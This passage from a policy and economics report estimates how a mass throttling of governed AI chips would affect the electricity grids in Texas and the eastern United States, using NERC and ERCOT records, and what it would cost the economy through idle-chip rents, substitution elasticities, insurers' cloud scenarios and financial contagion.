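6. Install instruments that record what sites do during disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid control rooms and data centres.

Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for not taking the actions. On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the American transmission grid, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year.

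Six days later, Virginia had its largest loss of demand yet. According to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a conductor overheated and pulled free from its fitting, probably because of badly tightened bolts. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which about a minute later led sites drawing another 1,099 MW to switch too. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, presumably because some demand had returned in between.

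Grid frequency reached 60.092 Hz when the data centres stopped drawing power. PJM, which operates the grid across Virginia and much of the eastern United States, cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centres resumed drawing power within half an hour. The large loss of demand moved the frequency so little because PJM was supplying almost 100,000 MW at the time and belongs to an even larger connected grid.

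NERC's first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability*). Wharton expected NERC's first phase to leave out minimum requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected during a disturbance. Those requirements should follow in 2027.

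### The limit in Texas

Losing the same amount of demand raises frequency much more on a smaller grid. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that faults near Odessa, Texas, removed about 1,600 MW of demand on 7 December 2022. Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz, an increase five times as large as the one in Virginia in 2024, and took twelve and a half minutes to return to normal. Large electronic loads accounted for only about 162 MW of the loss, while oil and gas sites accounted for much more.

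ERCOT first set its limit for simultaneous load loss at 2,600 MW. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that engineers searched past operating records for the worst conditions and chose 2:47 am on 12 March 2024. They looked mainly for a time when few power stations and batteries could quickly reduce their net output. Inertia was moderate then, but it is usually lowest when wind and solar power are plentiful, and wind and solar farms can cut their output quickly. The engineers also assumed that the lost demand would not return.

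ERCOT's limit on how much demand the Texas grid can lose at once is now 3,200 MW. In June 2026, ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* identified four groups of large customers that could each exceed that limit after a single disturbance if they drew all the power ERCOT had approved for them. Each group was still drawing less than 3,200 MW, and ERCOT may restrict their use if that changes.

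Other remedies seem weaker. Huang (2026) reports in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* that new transmission equipment would not solve the problem for most of the events ERCOT tested. Paying power stations and batteries to reduce output faster would not be effective either. For newer projects, ERCOT already forbids connections where one fault could directly cut off more than 1,000 MW.

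Texas also has ride-through rules, which NERC has yet to set. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes requirements that took effect on 1 August. Large computing sites must tolerate voltages within 10 percent of normal indefinitely, and a drop below 35 percent of normal for 0.15 seconds. After a deep dip, they must return to at least 90 percent of their previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Each of the six dips in Virginia in 2024 was short enough that these rules would have required a site to stay connected, at least if that dip had occurred on its own. But the rules exempt sites that were running by 14 November 2025 and many that had signed connection agreements by then.

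### Throttled chips compared with disconnected data centres

The Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid to protect their computers. Their chips could keep running on batteries and diesel generators, so a grid can lose a large load without any interruption to AI services. In a mass throttling, by contrast, the chips would stop while the buildings stayed connected to the grid, with their lights, networks and cooling still running.

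A throttled site takes only part of its demand off the grid, unlike one that disconnects. Suppose that out of every 100 MW an AI data centre draws, the accelerators use 60, other computer equipment uses 20, and cooling and electrical losses take up 20. If stopped accelerators still use a fifth of their normal power, demand falls immediately by 48 MW, or about half. The total drop might reach 70 percent once the cooling slows down and other equipment goes idle. These shares are assumptions, and they vary between sites.

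Ride-through rules would not prevent this first fall in demand, because they govern how a site responds to disturbances on the grid, and this fall would start with the chips failing. ERCOT (2026) has discussed a limit for AI sites whose demand swings up and down repeatedly, but that would not prevent the fall either, because it would allow occasional large changes in demand. Ride-through rules could still prevent a second fall like the one in July 2026, when working data centres reacted to high voltage that other data centres had caused.

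### The reference case on the Texas grid

Nobody publishes the power that AI chips draw on each grid, but the inventory allows a rough estimate. OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate the reference fleet would draw 16.5 gigawatts, including about 11.9 gigawatts in the United States if 72 percent of the fleet is there.

If Texas had a fifth of America's AI chips, those chips and their supporting equipment would have drawn about 2,400 MW at the end of 2025. This estimate may be too high. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) gives a peak of 3,352 MW for ERCOT's approved large loads combined, including cryptocurrency miners. For late 2026, the table multiplies the fleet by 2.5, which probably overstates its power use because newer chips do more work per watt.

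| Event | Immediate fall in Texas demand | Fall after cooling slows |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chips stop, end-of-2025 fleet | 600 MW | 800 MW |
| Half the chips stop, late-2026 fleet | 1,500 MW | 2,100 MW |
| All the chips stop, late-2026 fleet | 3,000 MW | 4,200 MW |

The immediate fall in demand matters most for stability, because cooling demand falls over minutes, which gives operators time to react. In the reference case today, Texas would immediately lose about 1,500 MW of demand, slightly less than half its limit and close to the loss it withstood in 2022. If the resulting high voltage caused other data centres to disconnect in the same proportion as in Virginia in July 2026, the total loss would be about 2,050 MW, still within the limit.

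The last row is more worrying. A faulty rule that applied to every chip in the United States could remove almost 3,000 MW from the Texas grid at once, and a second wave in the same proportion would bring the loss to about 4,100 MW. Operators could then no longer count on the grid remaining stable, though a blackout wouldn't be certain, since ERCOT based its limit on unusually bad conditions.

A data centre that runs entirely on its own generators, with no grid connection, has no effect on the grid when its chips stop. If a quarter of Texas's AI computing worked that way, the estimate of 1,500 MW would fall to about 1,100 MW. But if a site's generators are also connected to the grid, they may send their unused power into it unless their output falls as quickly as the chips' demand. The grid would then have the same surplus as if it had been supplying the site.

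The eastern grid would probably cope more easily. In the reference case, data centres across the country would stop drawing about 7,400 MW in late 2026. If two thirds of the loss outside Texas fell on the eastern grid, it would lose about 4,000 MW of demand, similar to the loss in July 2026 but spread over many states. Frequency might rise about as much as it did then, but voltage problems in any one place might be less severe.

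These figures apply only if the chips stop within seconds of each other. If a bad update instead spread steadily over 78 minutes, the length of time CrowdStrike's faulty file was available, electricity demand in Texas would fall by only about 19 MW a minute. A rule that every chip had downloaded in advance and that took effect at a set time would be much more dangerous, because the chips would all stop together.

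### When the chips start again

If the data centres all restarted at once, demand would jump before power stations could increase their output, so frequency and voltage would fall. NERC warned in its review of the 2024 incident that reconnecting large loads without control could cause problems, although it had not done so that time.

A sudden 1,500 MW increase in demand affects the grid much like the loss of a 1,500 MW power station. According to Texas RE, the Texas grid has to be able to lose 2,750 MW of generation without its frequency dropping below 59.3 Hz. The reference case falls within that margin, but restarting all the late-2026 chips together could exceed it. The margin would be smaller if a power station failed at the same time.

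After a one-hour stoppage, many of the power stations that had reduced output would still be running and could increase it again. After thirty days, some might have shut down for maintenance, and their owners would need notice to restart them. The chips might also draw more power than before the failure, because companies would be working through a backlog. Demand would rise more gradually because some jobs would have to wait for their checkpoints, but a company could not rely on those delays to protect the grid.

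Restarting in groups would be safer. Spreading the reconnection of 1,500 MW over an hour would add 25 MW a minute. NERC's review of the 2024 incident recommended that grid operators write limits on reconnection speed into their agreements with large customers. The authority behind governed accelerators could release licences or corrected rules in batches, on a schedule agreed with the grid operators. It could introduce new rules the same way, so that a mistake would stop only the first batch of accelerators.

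Batteries could smooth both the drop in demand and the restart. If a data centre's demand suddenly fell by 50 MW, batteries with about 4.2 MWh of spare capacity could charge from the grid so that the site's draw fell steadily over ten minutes. Batteries kept fully charged for emergencies couldn't do this, so the site would have to leave some capacity empty or buy extra. During the restart, the same batteries could supply some of the power while the site slowly increased its draw from the grid. Designers could also make governed accelerators slow down in stages instead of stopping at once, but a serious enough fault might bypass the stages.

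Grid operators can prepare by keeping more plants ready to change their output, but precautions have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. ERCOT has reduced the power it allows on some groups of lines because a sudden loss of demand nearby could overload them. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* explains that this forces power stations that send electricity through those lines to produce less.

The communication channels in NERC's alert connect control rooms with data centres. The body that approves rules for governed accelerators would need a similar channel, because it could switch thousands of megawatts of demand on or off without owning a data centre or a power line.

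## Estimates of the economic cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a mass throttling would cost. The closest figures are for ordinary outages. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, in which most operators put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000 and about one in five put it above $1 million. *Airport chaos, a software glitch, and the cost of downtime* (Robinson, 2024) reports that downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies a total of about $400 billion, or 9 percent of their profits. If that is an annual figure, it comes to $1.1 billion a day for downtime of every kind. Oxford Economics produced the estimate with Splunk, which sells software for detecting failures and so benefits if downtime looks expensive.

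Most of those outages hit one company or one data centre while the rest kept running, so the cost of losing half the world's AI chips has to be estimated indirectly. One method is to value the idle chips at their rental price. Another is to estimate the output that AI's users would lose, and a third is to adapt insurers' scenarios for the failure of a large cloud company.

The results overlap, so adding them would count the same loss more than once. Suppose a cloud company rents out a chip for $3 an hour, an AI company uses it to sell $5 worth of answers, and a customer uses those answers to produce work worth $8. If the chip stops for an hour, the economy loses at most $8, but adding the three amounts would give $16.

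### The rental value of idle chips

The rental method multiplies the number of idle chips by the hours they are idle and the hourly price of renting one. Rental prices vary a lot between chips, contracts and sources. The table converts recent prices into prices per H100-equivalent. It counts each Blackwell chip (B200 or B300) as 2.5 H100s and each H200 as one, because the H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed.

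| Chip and date in 2026 | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| H100, advertised median, mid-October | $3.53 | $3.53 |
| H100, 28 November | $2.95 | $2.95 |
| H200, 28 November | $6.88 | $6.88 |
| B200, 28 November | $9.52 | $3.81 |
| B300, 28 November | $10.85 | $4.34 |
| B200, early December (Ornn) | $8.92 | $3.57 |
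| B200, early December (SemiAnalysis) | $6.62 | $2.65 |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the late November prices from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) gives the December prices from Ornn and SemiAnalysis, two firms that track GPU rents. Nearly all of these prices fall between $2.50 and $4.50 per H100-equivalent. The H200 is the exception, perhaps because its larger memory suits inference.

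Large customers pay less. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from around 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI paid about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. If its fleet quadruples that year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the price falls to about $1.55 an hour.

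Anthropic's lease of SpaceXAI's chips in Memphis is harder to interpret, because accounts differ on what it covers. Epoch AI's newsletter of May 2026 describes a payment of up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's page on Colossus 1, updated in June, mentions only Colossus 1. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $6.20 an hour per H100-equivalent. If it also covered an equal amount of capacity at Colossus 2, the price would be $3.10.

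Colossus 1 cost an estimated $12.9 billion to build, so $15 billion a year for that site alone would repay the cost in about ten months. That makes the broader lease more likely. But SpaceX has charged very high rents elsewhere. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour, after Anthropic returned some chips. The old price also works out at $6.20 per H100-equivalent.

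Reports conflict on whether AI chip rents are rising or falling. Сизов reports that B200 rents rose 40 percent over three months on Ornn's index and 20 percent on SemiAnalysis's. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in November, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some customers had ordered too much. The rent increases and the surplus could both be real if the indexes mostly track short-term rentals and the surplus is in long contracts or particular places.

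Most of this evidence falls between $2 and $5 an hour. The table applies that range to the reference case, first with the end-of-2025 fleet and then with 2.5 times as many chips, roughly the late-2026 total.

| Fleet | Idle H100-equivalents | One hour | One day | Three days | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7.5 million | $15–38 million | $0.36–0.90 billion | $1.1–2.7 billion | $11–27 billion |
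| Late 2026 | 18.75 million | $38–94 million | $0.90–2.25 billion | $2.7–6.8 billion | $27–68 billion |

Epoch AI's unrounded figure for the fleet is 16 million. With that figure, 8 million would be idle, and the daily cost for the end of 2025 would be slightly higher, between $0.38 billion and $0.96 billion.

Chip rental prices can badly understate the economic cost of a mass failure. If one data centre fails, a hospital that would pay up to $50 an hour for a chip can rent another for $3, so it loses about $3 an hour. If a large share of chips stopped working at once, there might be no other chip to rent, and the hospital would lose the full $50 an hour. Rental prices also leave out the cost of repairs and of staff who can't do their jobs.

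In other ways, rents overstate the harm. Some chips would have been idle anyway, and owners can run postponed jobs later. Owners also save a little on electricity, about 9 cents an hour for a chip that draws 1.1 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

What AI's users would lose depends on how important AI is to the economy. Economists have a simple rule for this, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output as follows:

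percentage change in total output = (industry's sales ÷ total output) × percentage change in its productivity.

If an industry's sales equal 2 percent of a country's output and the industry becomes 1 percent less productive, the country's output falls by 0.02 percent. This relationship holds because customers buy a product until one more unit is worth only its price, so the price measures what the economy would lose without that last unit. A stoppage of AI chips resembles a fall in productivity because the owners still have all their chips but get nothing from half of them.

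To apply the rule, we need the AI industry's sales. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Reliable recent figures for the whole industry are harder to find, so the calculations below assume $150 billion a year, a little over three times Anthropic's rate in May. That is 0.125 percent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

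By Hulten's rule, losing half of these services would reduce world output by 0.0625 percent, or about $205 million a day. At $3 an hour, the rental method gives $1.35 billion a day for the late-2026 fleet, over six times as much. The main reason is that many chips are used for work that AI companies don't sell today, such as training future models or choosing advertisements on social networks. The owners of those chips think the work is worth its cost, but much of the benefit will come later or appear as another industry's sales.

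Token prices add to the uncertainty. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. The estimated value of an hour of computing may therefore depend heavily on whether we measure the cost of the chip or the revenue from its answers.

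A more basic problem is that Hulten's rule is for small shocks, and losing half the world's AI chips would be a large one. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) how badly the rule can fail for large shocks. In their example, electricity and the retailer Walmart have similar sales, so the rule treats them as equally important. But if half of Walmart's shops closed, people would shop elsewhere, whereas losing half of a country's electricity would stop work in almost every industry.

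Their correction accounts for rising prices. When an input is hard to replace and becomes scarce, its price can rise so much that buyers spend more on it in total. A better approximation uses the average of the input's share of spending before and after the shock. In the oil crises of the 1970s, for example, oil spending rose from 1.8 to 7.6 percent of world output. Under Hulten's rule, a 13 percent loss of oil would reduce output by 0.23 percent. With the average share of 4.7 percent, the estimated loss is 0.61 percent.

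The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one input with others. A high elasticity means that replacement is easy. At an elasticity of 1, total spending on an input stays the same as it becomes scarce, and below 1 it rises. In a standard model of the economy, output as a fraction of its normal level is

[(1 − *a*) + *a* × *x*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

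where *a* is AI's normal share of spending, *x* is the fraction of AI services still available and *σ* is the elasticity. The table uses *a* = 0.125 percent and *x* = one half.

| Elasticity of substitution | Price of remaining AI services | World output lost | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (Hulten's rule) | Unchanged | 0.06% | $0.21 billion |
| 1 | 2 times normal | 0.09% | $0.28 billion |
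| 0.5 | 4 times normal | 0.12% | $0.41 billion |
| 0.25 | 16 times normal | 0.29% | $0.95 billion |
| 0.1 | About 600 times normal | 5.3% | $18 billion |

The last row is hard to believe for today's economy. At any elasticity below 1, the model implies that output would fall to zero if AI services disappeared completely, yet the world managed almost entirely without chatbots in 2022. An elasticity of 0.5 or more seems more realistic for the economy as a whole, at least once people have had a few weeks to change how they work. It could be lower in the first few days.

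### Lost code and lost software

The 0.25 figure comes from programming, where AI use is heaviest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with Microsoft's internal data on who had started using AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because by 2026 many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

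The researchers measured output at several stages. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, asks colleagues to approve them in a pull request, and eventually publishes a finished version as a release. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work without supervision, made 180 percent more commits, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

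The gains shrink because people still have to review code, decide what to build and publish the result. A programmer whose agent writes three times as much code can't release three times as much software if the colleague who checks it works no faster than before. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time.

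If losing AI simply reversed these gains, the same developers would make 64 percent fewer commits but publish only 23 percent fewer releases. Suppose that 20 million programmers use these tools, that a day of each one's work is worth $300, and that AI companies leave 37.5 percent of requests unanswered, as in the bank example. The loss would be about $1.4 billion a day if measured by commits and about $0.5 billion if measured by releases. The number of programmers and the value of their work are invented, but the ratio between the two results comes from the study.

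Consumers might lose even less. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces they checked and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps did not rise. Many of the extra apps had almost no users, so few people would notice if a mass throttling delayed those apps by a month.

Complementarity can also make losses larger. When two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, adding more of one achieves little, but removing it can stop production. For now, programmers limit the damage because they can write code themselves. A company that has kept only enough programmers to review an agent's work might lose far more than 23 percent of its releases.

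The study has other limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have done so just before they became busier. The researchers checked for this by looking at activity in the preceding weeks and by testing tools that don't use AI, but these checks can't rule it out. They could judge the software's quality only indirectly and had little data on software that companies keep for internal use. They also cite a randomised trial in which coding agents slowed experienced developers by 19 percent, so some users might work faster without AI.

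### Insurers' scenarios for cloud failures

Insurers have studied cloud failures because one failure could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. In *Counting the Cost* (2017), the London insurance market Lloyd's and the analytics company Cyence considered a scenario in which attackers tamper with the software that cloud companies use to share servers among customers, causing many customers' servers to crash together. They estimated an average loss of $4.6 billion for a large event and $53 billion for an extreme one. The extreme event could cost from $15 billion to $121 billion, depending on which organisations it affected and how long it lasted.

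A second Lloyd's report, *Cloud Down* (2018), is easier to adapt because it specifies the duration. Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide estimated that if one of the three largest cloud providers in the United States went offline for three to six days, American businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion. Insurance would cover about a fifth of that. If the lower figure is for three days and the higher for six, the loss is roughly $2.4 billion a day.

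The reference case differs from this scenario in four ways, and a rough conversion multiplies by a factor for each:

- All providers lose chips, not just one, so the loss triples.
- The event is worldwide. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the loss quadruples.
- Databases, websites and payment systems keep working. If a tenth of the business that a cloud failure interrupts depends on AI chips, the loss falls by 90 percent.
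- Half the chips still work, so 37.5 percent of requests fail instead of all of them.

The result is 2.4 × 3 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.375 ≈ $1.1 billion a day. The 0.1 is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. With values from 5 to 20 percent, the loss over three days would be between $1.6 billion and $6.5 billion. The $2.4 billion is probably too low for today because cloud computing has grown enormously since 2018. But AI companies could reduce the loss by moving chips from research to serving customers.

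The conversion doesn't work for the other two durations. Thirty days is far longer than the three to six days in *Cloud Down*. One hour is too short because companies lose little in the first hour of most cloud failures.

### Postponed work and higher prices

None of these estimates subtracts the work that people do later. Let *r* be the share of lost output that they eventually make up and *k* the extra cost of doing so, such as overtime pay, as a share of that output's value. The net loss is then

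initial loss × (1 − *r* + *r* × *k*).

Wu's study of outages suggests that *r* is about a quarter within three days, though people may have recovered more later. The table assumes that people recover 90 percent of their work after a one-hour stoppage, 50 percent after three days and 25 percent after thirty days, at an extra cost of 20 percent. It starts from the output estimates for perfect substitutes and for an elasticity of 0.25.

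| Duration | Output lost at first | Share that remains lost | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | $9–40 million | 28% | $2–11 million |
| Three days | $0.6–2.9 billion | 60% | $0.4–1.7 billion |
| Thirty days | $6–29 billion | 80% | $5–23 billion |

Prices would affect who got the remaining computing. Recent shortages and surpluses give only a faint idea of how far prices would move. The rent for an H100 rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 in early September 2026, as companies that couldn't get newer chips rented old ones, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). In November, the head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies might return about a gigawatt of computing to the market, as Сизов reports. Ornn saw only a slight, one-off fall in short-term rents after the limits were introduced.

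At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a gigawatt would power only 2 or 3 percent of the late-2026 fleet. No one has observed how rents respond when half the supply disappears in a minute. If rents rose 16-fold, as the model implies at an elasticity of 0.25, a chip that rents for $3 an hour would rent for $48.

Higher rents transfer money from customers to the owners of working chips, so the economy as a whole loses nothing from them. Suppose that a tenth of the 18.75 million surviving H100-equivalents were on short-term rental and their price tripled to $9 an hour. Customers would pay the owners an extra $270 million a day. Companies with long contracts would avoid the increase as long as their own chips still worked.

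High prices can direct chips to more urgent work, but only to the extent that buyers with more urgent work can pay more. An advertising company, for example, could easily outbid a hospital. High prices could also help customers indirectly by giving AI developers with spare servers a strong reason to rent them out.

### Who would bear the loss

Contracts would determine how AI companies, their suppliers and their customers shared the loss. Epoch AI says Anthropic was expected to spend about $6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or $2 billion a month. If half its chips stopped for thirty days, the rent on them would come to about $1 billion. Anthropic would lose that money if its contracts required payment anyway, and the cloud companies would lose it if the contracts suspended rent during a failure.

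Anthropic would also lose sales. Its revenue is $45 billion a year, or about $3.7 billion every thirty days, so failing to answer 37.5 percent of requests over that period could cost it $1.4 billion. The actual loss depends on how customers pay. Those who pay for each token would pay less, while subscribers might keep paying unless they cancelled or received refunds. Subscribers who kept paying would bear much of the loss themselves.

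Insurance would probably cover only a small part of the loss. Policies for lost business often have a waiting period of eight hours or more, so a one-hour stoppage would lead to few claims. For a three-day stoppage, insurers might pay about a fifth of the loss, as in *Cloud Down*. A thirty-day stoppage would exhaust many policies' limits, and insurers would argue over whether a faulty government rule counted as an insured event.

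Customers could also sue whoever caused the fault, as Delta sued CrowdStrike. Suing would be more complicated with governed chips, because the chipmaker, the programmers of the rule and the stakeholders who signed it might all blame one another, and a government among them might be immune from such claims. Unless the rules for governed chips settled liability in advance, whoever first suffered the losses would probably bear most of them.

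### Debts and share prices

AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, so a mass throttling could also harm lenders and investors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another.

According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers, the technology companies that own the largest data centres, to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. The Bank puts their combined debts and other commitments above $4 trillion. That figure includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler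 Exposure* (2026). It is the total the companies owe or might have to pay, not a forecast of losses.

Much of the money goes through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for a single project. Such a company might borrow to build a data centre and use the rent from an AI company to repay the loan. A hyperscaler might guarantee the rent, and might also be an investor in the AI company. If the chips stopped, trouble could spread in the following way:

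1. The AI company loses sales and withholds rent for chips that don't work.
2. The special purpose vehicle draws on its cash reserves to pay its lenders.
3. If the reserves run out, the lenders call on the hyperscaler's guarantee.
4. Lenders to similar projects become nervous and charge more, so weaker companies can't refinance their debts.

The effects of a single month without rent might not go beyond the second step. If the owner of Colossus 1 had borrowed the site's entire cost of $12.9 billion at 8 percent, it would owe $86 million a month in interest. A company with a modest reserve could pay that. But a small cloud company that depended on one tenant and had a large loan due that month could fail, even if its chips soon worked again. EconoTimes reports that lenders were already demanding higher interest from lower-rated borrowers linked to AI.

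Lower investor expectations could do more damage than missed payments. If a regulator's faulty rule accidentally stopped half the world's AI chips, investors might expect it to happen again and value every data centre less. The Bank of England warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. In a severe shock, investors who had lost money on shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no connection to AI.

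Companies on the Nasdaq, the American exchange that lists many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, according to Morningstar, before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing, but other markets suffered little, and the Bank of England judged that Britain's financial system had been resilient. This is only somewhat reassuring, because no chips had broken, and a mass throttling would reduce income as well as share prices.

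The cost range should exclude falls in share prices because they reflect investors' guesses about many years of future profits, including the lost sales that the other estimates already count. They can also reverse within days. The November fall was nearly 60 times the highest rental estimate for a thirty-day stoppage, so even a small change in share prices would outweigh the other estimates. A financial crisis that led to bankruptcies and unemployment would be a real additional cost, but none of the three methods can estimate it.

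### The cost for each duration

The table shows each method's estimate for the late-2026 fleet. The overall range runs from the lowest credible result to the highest and excludes the cost of any wider financial crisis.

| | One hour | Three days | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental value of idle chips | $38–94 million | $2.7–6.8 billion | $27–68 billion |
| Output lost after postponement | $2–11 million | $0.4–1.7 billion | $5–23 billion |
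| Adapted cloud scenario | – | $1.6–6.5 billion | – |
| Overall range | $2–200 million | $0.4–7 billion | $5–70 billion |
| Most influential assumption | Time to restart training | Share of work postponed | How easily people can replace AI |

For the one-hour case, the top of the range depends mainly on how quickly training restarts. At a rent of $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, the lost hour of computing is worth $56 million. But interrupted training jobs would leave working chips idle too, perhaps for hours. If the leading laboratories had 7.5 million H100-equivalents in research and all of those chips stayed idle for seven more hours, the total would rise to about $210 million. Changing the rent from $2 to $5 matters less.

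Losing half the chips for three days would probably cost a few billion dollars, similar to the estimated losses of large American companies from the CrowdStrike failure. The easiest response to such a short outage is to wait. At a rent of $3, the lost computing time is worth $4.1 billion if nobody makes up any of the work. If people recover 90 percent of the work at an extra cost of 20 percent, the loss falls to $1.1 billion. The value of the lost research is especially uncertain, because a three-day delay to a model that takes months to build may cost society very little.

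After thirty days, people can no longer postpone most of their work, so the cost depends on whether they can do it another way. A loss in the tens of billions of dollars seems most likely. Even $70 billion would be only 0.7 percent of world output in that time. Before adjusting for postponed work, lowering the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.1 would raise the estimated thirty-day loss of output from $29 billion to more than $500 billion. The overall range excludes the higher figure because most people and companies were working without these services only a few years ago.

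## How the stakes change as reliance on AI grows

The cost estimates so far, up to about $70 billion for thirty days, are for a world that only recently began to rely on AI. In a few years, the same fault could do much more damage. The increase depends on three things that can grow at different speeds: the amount of computing, the number of tasks people give to AI, and the difficulty of doing those tasks without it.

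Computing is the easiest to measure, and the capacity chipmakers sell is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Tasks are harder to count, but Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents at the upper bound, if they run on cheap models. The number of tasks need not grow in line with computing, however, because a company that replaces a thousand short chatbot answers with one long job for a coding agent may use the same number of chips for far fewer tasks.

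The difficulty of managing without AI has no standard measure, and it can rise while the other two stay the same. Suppose a tax office uses AI to read handwritten forms. When its last experienced clerk retires, its use of AI stays the same, but it no longer has anyone experienced to take over if the AI fails.

### A simple model of growing reliance

Let *V* be the value of the tasks that a failure stops each day, *n* the share of them with no fallback, and *t* the length of the failure in days. Then

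loss = *V* × *n* × *t*.

The table applies this to two made-up years. The 37.5 percent comes from the earlier example of a busy fleet that loses half its chips, and all the other inputs are illustrative.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of tasks given to AI, per day | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of tasks the failure stops | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Value of affected tasks, per day | $0.75 billion | $3.75 billion |
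| Share of those with no fallback | 10% | 40% |
| Loss in one hour | $3 million | $63 million |
| Loss in three days | $225 million | $4.5 billion |
| Loss in thirty days | $2.25 billion | $45 billion |

The loss grows 20-fold because five times as much work depends on AI and a task is four times as likely to have no fallback. If the share of tasks with a fallback had stayed the same, the thirty-day loss in the later year would be only $11 billion. The formula doesn't include the number of chips, so if the fleet had grown tenfold between the two years, the loss per failed chip would have doubled.

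The share of AI's tasks with no fallback can rise if existing fallbacks decay or if people give AI new tasks that nobody has ever done by hand.

The model is crude because it treats every fallback as perfect, although a person who takes over from AI is often slower. It also keeps *n* fixed during the failure, although people would improvise. If companies found a way to do half of the remaining stranded tasks every ten days, the thirty-day loss in the later year would fall from $45 billion to about $19 billion. If halving them took twenty days because fewer people remembered how to do the work, the loss would be about $28 billion. Lost skills can therefore raise the cost both by leaving more tasks stranded at the start and by slowing the recovery.

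### Programmers who would rather not work without AI

Some of the best evidence that programmers' fallbacks are weakening comes from an attempt to measure the benefits of AI. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. It began a second trial that August with 57 programmers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

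In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI use. Another said that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

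Lower pay may explain some of the refusals, since METR had cut its rate from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks the programmers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

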